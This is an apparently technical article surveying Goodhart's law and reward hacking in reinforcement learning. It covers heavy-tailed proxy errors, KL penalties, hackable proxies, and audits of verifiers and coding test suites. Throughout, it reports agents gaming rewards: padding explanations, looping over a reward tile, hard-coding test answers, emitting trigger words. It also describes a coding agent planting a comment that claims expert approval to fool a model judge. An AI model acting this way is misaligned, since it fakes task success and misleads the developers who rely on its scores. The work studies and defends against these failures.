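Before training, a developer can score a sample of the untrained model's attempts with the proxy, ask experts to judge the same attempts, and compare the results. A high correlation means that the proxy ranks those attempts roughly as the experts do. But training changes which attempts the model makes, so the developer is relying on a correlation measured on ordinary attempts for attempts that training has selected for their high scores.

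### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it for control. A later, more familiar wording is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

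- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect score also selects for luck. If a model judge's scores vary from one reading to the next, the highest-scoring of an agent's 1,000 bug fixes is probably a good fix that also got a generous reading.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary customer-service agents, those that close requests faster may also be better, but the fastest possible agent closes every request unread.
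- Causal: the intervention itself breaks the relationship. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of informative answers, which tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may learn to credit length, and an agent that pads its answers then scores higher without improving them.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals from the developer's manipulates the proxy. For example, a coding agent might leave a comment for the model judge claiming that an expert has already approved the code.

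These mechanisms often occur together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the regressional mechanism the easiest to handle, because a developer who knows how noisy a score is can discount it. The extremal mechanism is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation against a learned reward model leads to outputs that were rare in its training data, where its scores are less reliable.

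An online critique, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one does not seem to be what Goodhart's law was about. The second objection has some merit if the errors are normally distributed, because the best score then overstates the true value but further selection still helps. But if very large errors are common enough, selection can favour lucky scores and make the result worse.

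### The best of 1,000 attempts

Suppose an attempt's score U is the sum of its true value V and an independent error X, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, and its correlation with the true value is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The highest score therefore averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given score:

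$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}\,u = \frac{u}{2}$$

The highest-scoring attempt thus has an expected true value of only about 2.3. If the developer could select by true value instead, the best attempt would average 3.24.

The correlation also weakens among the attempts that selection favours, falling from 0.71 across all attempts to about 0.30 within the top 1% by score. Attempts with nearly equal scores differ mainly in how much of the score is luck.

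More searching still helps in this example. The best of a million attempts has an average score of 6.9 and an average value of 3.4. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which analyses the same model, finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors are normal.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay, or formally if

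$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

If a reward for fast code measures how many times faster a program runs than the original, a program that exits without doing the work might score a million.

The error now follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails, instead of a normal distribution. The true value is still standard normal and independent of the error.

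| Attempts | Top score, normal error | Its expected value | Top score, heavy-tailed error | Its expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 140 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, searching through more attempts makes the selected one worse. The new error also has three times the variance, but this explains only part of the drop. If the error were normal with the same variance, the attempt selected from 1,000 would have an expected value of 1.6.

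The tail of the error distribution matters because it affects how an attempt is likely to have reached a high score. An attempt could score 10 with a value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a value of 0, which is average, and an error of 10. With the original normal error, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. With the heavy-tailed error, the second is about 20,000 times as likely as the first.

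Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the metric's error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of attempts scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all attempts as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law* finds an even stronger effect when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the value's, with higher scores going with lower value among the top scores.

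### Why a KL penalty may not help

A KL penalty, which reduces the policy's reward as it moves away from its starting point, may not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues show that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from its starting point.

Their proof constructs such a policy. Choose a very high score t, and raise the probability of outputs that score above t until it equals c/t, for some constant c. Otherwise leave the outputs in their original proportions. The high-scoring outputs now contribute at least c to the average score, and the divergence from the starting policy is roughly

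$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{P(U > t)}$$

As t rises, c/t shrinks towards zero. The logarithm grows because scores above t were rare to begin with, but under a heavy tail it grows too slowly to offset the shrinking c/t. The divergence therefore approaches zero while the average score stays at c or more, however large c is.

In the heavy-tailed example, let c = 10 and t = 10,000. One output in 1,000 now scores above 10,000, which raises the average score by about 15. The KL divergence is about 0.02, so with the coefficient of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, the penalty is about 0.0008. Performance on the goal barely changes, because the other 999 outputs are no better than before and the outputs that exploit the metric are of average quality.

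With the original normally distributed errors, raising the average score by 15 requires a KL divergence of at least 56, and half of the gain is real. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$. This raises the average value and the average error by 1/β each, so a weaker penalty leads to better work. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average value keeps rising as the penalty weakens for any light-tailed errors, provided that the errors are independent of the value and the value has no upper limit.

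The construction shows that a harmful policy exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues expect ordinary training with a KL penalty to increase both the reward and the divergence, and this training might still improve results on the goal. They also point out that a bounded reward rules out this particular failure. For example, a test suite that returns 0 or 1 cannot produce a score of 10,000. But bounding a reward creates another problem where extreme results matter. If an agent trades shares and its reward is clipped profit, a loss far below the limit gets the same reward as a loss at the limit, so the agent has no reason to avoid the larger one.

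One study tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences with two open models. The scores mostly looked approximately normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The study also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, but the best one it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search did not cover all possible sequences, so a rare and much larger error could still exist.

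A proxy can stop improving the goal under optimisation even if its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Gao and colleagues trained policies against reward models and found that performance on the goal eventually fell as optimisation continued. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those reward models depended on the quality of the answer. They give the example of a score that is exact for very good and very bad work but has normal errors, with a standard deviation of 2, for work within one standard deviation of average. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling work. As the score threshold rises, the expected value of the work above it levels off at 1, the top of the middling range. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the highest scores come disproportionately from the upper end of that range.

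### Hackable proxies

These examples assume a particular kind of error. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any imperfect proxy can be safe to optimise without such assumptions. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's expected return and lowers the goal's. Formally, two reward functions with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$ are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

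$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the goal. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

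Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, and another cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. Moving from the first to the second raises the proxy from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the goal from 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states, where rewards depend on the state and the action. If two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), then either they rank all the policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. An imperfect proxy is therefore hackable on this set unless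 either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same return.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count, the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. If two rewards increase in different directions in the space of visit counts, and every small change of policy is available, then some small change raises one reward and lowers the other.

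The same argument works for any set of policies that contains an open set, which means at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The set of policies whose proxy return is close to the maximum contains an open set, and so does the set of policies that behave almost deterministically. The argument therefore still applies when only one of these sets is considered.

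The result does not hold for every restricted set of policies. For a finite set, Skalse and colleagues prove that every goal has some unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and still distinguishes between some of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in that theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and a developer's test suite may not be one. For infinite sets that contain no open set, such a proxy may or may not exist.

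A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and next token, so the set of policies it can represent does not contain an open set. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to language models, but their proxies may still be hackable.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't establish whether training will reduce performance on the goal, or by how much. A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never reach the policies it misranks. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change, so it matters little that its reward would rank that policy too low.

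### Why the goal can rise before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same weighted sum to explain what happens during training. A policy's visit counts can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's measures how much they disagree. As long as the angle is below 90° and the policy is inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the goal's return. Once the policy reaches a face, it can raise the proxy's return further only by moving along that face, which may lower the goal's return.

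Suppose a coding agent divides its steps between repairing the causes of bugs, hiding their symptoms and idling. If it spent all its steps on repairs, both the proxy and the goal would be 1. If it only hid symptoms, the proxy would be 1.2 and the goal 0.5. Idling is worth nothing. The agent starts out mostly idle, and training always moves it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

| Stage | Repairing | Hiding symptoms | Idle | Proxy | Goal |
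|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| No idle time left | 42% | 58% | 0% | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.20 | 0.50 |

At first the agent replaces idling with both kinds of work, which raises the proxy and the goal. Once no idle time is left, it can raise the proxy further only by giving up repairs. This second stage accounts for only a small part of the proxy's increase but lowers the goal by more than a quarter.

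Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. It requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the goal. Training stops before the first update for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in the proxy per unit of distance moved. On the right, $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$, computed after removing any part of the reward that no change of policy can affect, is the largest possible gain per unit of distance. An update at an angle φ to the proxy's direction achieves a fraction cos φ of that largest gain. The goal's direction may be up to θ further from the update, so the update is sure to raise the goal only if φ + θ < 90°, or equivalently cos φ > sin θ.

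In the bug-fixing example the angle is about 39°, so the threshold is 63% of the largest gain. The first stage achieves 100% of that gain and the second about 16%, so the rule stops training when the idle time runs out, which is when the goal peaks.

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small simulated environments, including gridworlds and randomly generated ones, by optimising many proxies at different distances from the goal. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and a fall was less likely when the proxy was close to the goal. The stopping rule prevented every fall. But because it stops optimisation as soon as any goal within the angle θ might suffer, it left on average between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward unrealised, depending on the environment.

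The rule would be hard to apply to a language-model agent. The developer would have to estimate visit counts over an enormous number of states. Bounding the angle would also require an independent way to measure the goal. If the true angle is larger than the bound, the guarantee fails.

### Do more capable agents exploit more?

In an early systematic test, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a simulated diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, mainly through the size of their neural networks. More capable agents generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they did worse on the goal, and with four of those five the drop was sudden.

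In one traffic task, the goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto a highway, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway moved faster while the people on the ramp were stuck.

Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would have missed most of these problems. Pan and colleagues measured it early in training and again when the proxy reward was highest, and it was usually lower the second time but still clearly positive. A proxy can rank most attempts correctly and still overrate the one behaviour that optimisation favours.

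More capable agents did not always do worse on the goal. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded the player's plane for surviving without shooting, while the goal was a high game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points from checkpoints.

In a newer test, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* trained language models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on text gridworlds, using GRPO with a small KL penalty. The models were trained only on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measured the intended behaviour. One gridworld is a simplified boat race that gives points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Before training, all four models did badly on both rewards, and the observed reward was slightly lower than the hidden one. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had learned to step back and forth over a single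 arrow. This earned them an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward of about 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task, with a hidden reward of 48 but an observed reward of 24. The exploit therefore earned almost as much observed reward as racing properly, which left little basis for favouring laps under GRPO even if the smaller models had tried them. According to the paper, they never did. They found the nearest source of reward at once, and training reinforced it before they had explored anything else. The problem persisted when training compared individual steps, when the model was prompted to explore, and when it was shown more of its own history. A small bonus for randomness had no effect, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

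In another gridworld, the observed reward penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always penalises it. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In these runs, the gap between the two rewards grew from little or nothing before training to roughly 15 points.

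The paper concludes that training did not correct the exploitation, but its figures also show that performance on the goal improved. In the supervisor task, the hidden reward before training was −56 for the 7-billion-parameter model and −62.5 for the larger one. Much of the gain probably came from learning to finish the task. The budget ran out before the largest model's runs on these two tasks had converged. In this experiment, more training on a flawed reward widened the gap, but there is no evidence that larger models exploited the reward more. The model that raced properly was by far the largest of those mentioned here.

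### Useful models from imperfect proxies

Developers have nevertheless trained many useful models on imperfect proxies. *DeepSeekMath* improved its accuracy with a learned reward model, and Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had "usually been avoidable in practice" with some care.

The theory allows for a hackable proxy to be optimised without being hacked, and in about four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, performance on the true goal never fell. If the metric's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimisation continues to help. Training also starts from a model that already behaves reasonably, and it usually ends long before the model reaches the highest possible score.

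Whether optimising a metric counts as harmful also depends on what the agent is compared with. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that theoretical work too often compares agents with the best possible result, although a suboptimal agent can still be beneficial. It sets the threshold for harm at the outcome if nobody deployed the agent. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly use a reference policy as the baseline in their definition of hackability, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). A proxy that correlates with the goal under the reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the goal than the reference policy.

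By that definition, the proxy in the bug-fixing example is not hackable if the reference is the agent before training, because the agent's score on the goal rises from 0.30 to 0.50. But the score had reached 0.71 earlier in training, so the later training was overoptimisation, which is training that continues after increases in the proxy stop improving the goal score. A developer who compared only the first and last versions would see that training had made the agent more useful, but not that an earlier version was better.

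Past success with a reward is also limited evidence that it will work under stronger optimisation. Kwa and colleagues argue that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training on flawed reward models has worked so far, because it offers no protection against heavy-tailed errors and may offer little when errors depend on quality. If a reward worked well in a short run and a developer reuses it in a much longer one, or with an agent that can find solutions the first could not, the earlier result shows only that the reward worked for the behaviour the first agent reached.

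## Testing the reward before training on it

Before training, a developer can test a verifier on work of known quality. The developer collects good and bad examples, including deliberately bad work that might pass, scores them with the verifier and compares the results with the true scores. After fixing any faults, the developer repeats the test with new examples. The same method works for test suites, model judges and security scanners. It requires no trained agent and usually costs far less than a training run.

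### Selection error and the average gap

Suppose an agent must explain why a company rejected an expense claim. Experts assign true scores to four explanations, and the verifier scores the same four. The last two columns show the advantages that GRPO would compute from each set of scores.

| Explanation | True score | Verifier's score | Gap | Advantage from true scores | Advantage from verifier's scores |
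|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | +1.26 | +0.37 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.48 | +0.67 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.29 | +0.67 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.45 | −1.72 |

Selection error is the chance that a verifier gives the worse of two pieces of work the higher score, with a tie counting as half an error. The four explanations form six pairs. The verifier wrongly scores A below both B and C, which makes two errors, and it ties B and C, which adds half an error. The selection error is therefore 2.5/6, or about 0.42. A perfect verifier would have a selection error of 0, and random scores would give about 0.5.

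The average gap is the verifier's mean score minus the mean true score, which is +0.1 here. The verifier is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

Overestimating every score by the same amount does no harm under GRPO. If the verifier added 0.1 to every true score, the average gap would still be +0.1, but the selection error would be 0 and the advantages would be correct. In the example, the harm comes from the verifier ranking the explanations in the wrong order. Explanation C's true score is below average, so training should make it less likely, but the verifier's scores reinforce it almost twice as strongly as A, the best explanation.

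Suppose C scored well because the verifier missed an invented company rule, and repairing the verifier lowers C's score to 0.4. A and B are then the only pair in the wrong order, so the selection error falls to 0.17 and the average gap to −0.025. The developer should still test the repaired verifier on new explanations, because it may catch that invented rule but miss others.

### Finding bad work that passes

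Expert scoring is slow, but a developer can often produce work of known quality by editing a correct answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) uses edits that preserve the answer's meaning, such as writing 0.5 for 1/2, and edits that change it. The verifier should accept the first kind and reject the second, so any other verdict is certainly an error, and finding these errors doesn't require a human judge.

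*Veritas* (2026) did something similar with code. It took the reference solutions of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written tests, and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks, although *Veritas* describes these tests as the strongest it examined. Removing single lines produced full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of them the missing line was only a comment or documentation, so a developer who damages work to test a reward needs to check that the result is actually worse.

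A model judge also needs a consistency check. *Veritas* tested a judge that compares answers with a list of facts. When the judge scored identical inputs twice with the randomness setting at zero, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. Its instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, but on 100 tasks it rejected numbers that were 4% off.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, automated the search for bad work with fuzzing, which exposes bugs by giving a program many altered inputs. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code. The mathematics verifier accepted the first number anywhere in an answer. The three verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong inputs. Ray planted the bugs, so these rates do not show how common such bugs are in practice.

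Ray then added checks one at a time to find out which mattered. For mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 83% to 23%. Checking for contradictory answers made no difference, but a tighter numerical comparison eliminated the remaining errors. For code, the faulty verifier accepted a program that only printed the expected result. Requiring the program to return the result cut accepted errors from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests eliminated the rest.

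A low rate of accepted errors can be misleading. An existing tool for checking tool calls rejected all 80 of Ray's wrong examples, but only because it could not read any of them. A stricter mathematics checker accepted none of 60 wrong answers, while a common open-source one accepted 10. However, the stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the test, compared with 90 for the common one. A developer also needs to measure how much correct work the verifier accepts and how much work it can read.

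### The access-control experiment

These tests show what a verifier gets wrong, but not what an agent would learn by training against it. Finding that out requires a true score for every attempt during training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task where a program can compute that score. The task uses access-control policies, which are rules for allowing or blocking an action, such as an agent's request to use a tool. In their artificial policies, the decision depends on ten features of the request, including the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to check them all. A language model must state the policy's decision and name the features that led to it.

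A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if it would stop being sufficient without any one of its features. Precision, P, is the share of the named features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall, R, is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation names, using the reason it covers best. The true score combines the two, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision:

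$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a policy blocks a request based only on its tool, its destination and the user's earlier violations. An explanation that names just those three features scores 1. One that also names five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.55.

The researchers built verifiers with seven kinds of fault. Before training, they audited the verifiers using explanations they had written for 60 requests, some accurate and others deliberately incomplete, padded or wrong. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The exact program also scored every attempt, but only the controls trained on its scores. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731 on 96 requests from policies outside the training set.

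| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | True score after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only how far the named features guarantee the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of features as named or not named | 0.043 | 0.821 |
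| Noise, 15% | Misreads 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | Uses a language model to identify the named features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

(The judge's selection error comes from a separate audit on the training policies.)

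Under the sufficiency verifier, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its reasons with extra features. Naming another feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so padding cannot lower the reported score and often raises it. The average number of named features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations contained fewer words than before, so a check on length would have missed the problem. The recall-only verifier also led to padding. Its reported score was 0.974, and the true score was 0.692.

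The outcome-only verifier failed differently, because nearly every attempt stated the right decision and so scored 1. In 137 of 150 steps, every attempt in the group got the same score and therefore an advantage of zero, so the model learned almost nothing while its reported score was perfect. The verifier's selection error was close to 0.5 because it gave good and bad explanations the same score when both stated the right decision.

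The outdated policy did little harm. Its scores were more than 0.3 too low by the end of training, but it still ranked explanations almost correctly. The model judge did as well as the exact program, but only in a single run.

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true score after exact training minus the true score after training with the degraded verifier. In their first set of runs, it was roughly

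$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error, $u$ is the share of steps in which the attempts' scores differ, and β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and useful scores in half the steps, the predicted damage is 0.18 for an optimistic verifier and 0.08 for a pessimistic one. The researchers' explanation is that an optimistic verifier gives the model a bad behaviour to move towards, while a pessimistic one mostly withholds credit from good behaviour.

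The size of the effect did not replicate. The researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten runs with different software, some of which also used a second model. Damage was positive in all ten and statistically clear in seven, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Differences in numerical precision and the number of trained parameters did not explain the discrepancy. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit of selection error, but the ratio could have been anywhere from 1 to 10.5. Even in the original runs, only about a third of the 0.218 was a decline from the starting score, and the rest was missed improvement that exact training would have produced.

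The models were also small, at or below about 4 billion parameters, and used one training recipe. The audit depended on the researchers thinking of padding, because the sufficiency verifier would have looked much better without padded explanations in the test set. Even the exact score can reward padding. On real access-control policies that the models had not seen, the padding model got the highest $F_1$, 0.779, although its precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest, because naming nearly every feature works well when most of them are relevant.

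### Are noisy verifiers good enough?

A verifier can make two kinds of error on pass/fail tasks. A false positive is an accepted error, and a false negative is correct work that the verifier rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that noise mainly affects how fast a model learns, as long as the verifier accepts correct work more often than wrong work. If $r$ is 1 for correct work and 0 for wrong work, and errors are random, the expected score is

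$$\text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR})\, r$$

where FPR is the share of wrong work that passes and FNR is the share of correct work that fails. If a verifier passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, wrong answers average 0.3 and correct ones 0.8. Over many attempts, training still favours correct answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of incorrect rewards on short Python problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed the test results for the whole group of attempts with some probability. Reversing every result turns each advantage A into −A, so with a 20% chance of reversal the average advantage is 0.8A − 0.2A = 0.6A, which is smaller but has the same sign. The final score was within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result at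 noise rates up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%.

The current version of this paper claims no general threshold for how much noise training can tolerate, although other papers cite the work as evidence that training tolerates 15% noise. At 20% noise, the uncertainty interval includes a loss of 2.9 points. At the same noise rate, errors that affect individual attempts, and so change their order within a group, appeared to do more harm, but most of those settings had only one or two runs. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a model judge, the best score was 0.871 with a larger judge and 0.704 with a smaller one, compared with 0.900 for real tests.

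Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, also used random errors, but varied false positives and false negatives separately. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school-level word problems. They report that false negatives did more harm than false positives, and that extra attempts per problem did not remove the harm from the errors.

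Their evidence on false negatives is weak. For the smaller model, their fitted formula predicts that 30% false positives alone would lower final accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while 30% false negatives alone would lower it by about 2. For the larger model, the formula predicts that either type of error alone, at the same rate, would raise accuracy by about 8 points. They ran each setting only once.

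Real verifiers often make the same mistake every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals using verifiers with such systematic errors. Systematic false negatives (correct answers rejected) mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both went on to improve at arithmetic.

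Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and mostly still did the arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving early because nearly every attempt passed. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because, along with the word, the model wrote Python-like code and made up its output.

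The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted slight errors in only one direction. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error, weighted by the share of useful steps, as the predictor that Egashira and colleagues lacked. But when both the true score and the verifier's score are pass or fail, selection error is just the average of the two error rates:

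$$\text{selection error} = \frac{\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}}{2}$$

The one-sided verifier would therefore also have had the lower selection error on the model's initial answers. The measure would have helped only if the test set had already contained many of the answers that training later produced.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as noise. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that random reversals are a poor model of rule-based verifiers, which usually give the same result every time. It also argues that one earlier study found robustness to noise because its supposedly noisy data still contained correct answers. Unlike random errors, a repeated false positive keeps rewarding the same mistake, so a model can learn to make it. With a repeated false negative, the model can still find another correct answer that passes, if one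 exists. When errors are systematic, this is a reason to prefer a verifier that is slightly too strict, although a model learns nothing about a task if the verifier rejects every correct answer to it.

### Audits of coding tests

Test suites are a common source of systematic errors because a suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks accept incorrect fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Rajan gave a language model the issue, the tests and part of the correct fix, and told it to write a fix that would pass without solving the problem. The first version of the paper reported that 14 of 49 tasks accepted an incorrect fix, which later papers cite as 28.5%. The current version reports 11 tasks, or 22.4%, because three of the 14 had passed only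 with the correct fix.

The rate also depends on the attacker. With a stronger model, it averaged 57.8% over three runs. When that model could see none of the correct fix, as would be the case for an agent in training, the rate was 32.0%. These figures include any fix that behaved differently from the reference, and some of those may be valid alternatives. The 32.0% rate falls to 10.2% when it includes only fixes that behaved differently on inputs the issue describes.

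An attack shows what the tests allow, which may be much worse than what agents normally submit. *Veritas* found that about a third of DeepSWE tasks gave full marks to an incomplete solution, and Rajan's attacks succeeded on 8% of all tasks. But Rajan's review of 1,344 passing solutions submitted by leading models found only 0.9% to be wrong. The review used models instead of people and counted only clear cases, so the true share may be higher.

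Rajan also checked a dataset that developers had already used for training, made up of 5,016 attempts that had passed their tests. In a sample of 873, a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One of those fixes detected the random numbers that the test used and returned answers from a prewritten table.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether such errors affect training, using 250 short Python tasks, each with about three original tests and about a hundred extra ones. Zhang first sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original tests and another on the extra tests, with five runs each.

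The audit predicted well which tasks would reward wrong code during training (rank correlation 0.80). About 48% of the rewarded solutions that failed the extra tests were wrong, and most of the others failed for reasons that did not establish a real bug. Even so, the two groups differed by only 0.20 percentage points on held-out tasks, and the data ruled out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points for the extra tests.

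The model did not appear to learn to exploit the tests. Wrong solutions passed about as often at the start of training as later, and the untrained model made the same errors. Egashira and colleagues' results may differ because a trigger word works on every problem, so the model can learn it as a general habit, while a gap in one task's tests often helps only on that task. Larger models or longer training might still find exploits that work across tasks.

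### Checking the repairs

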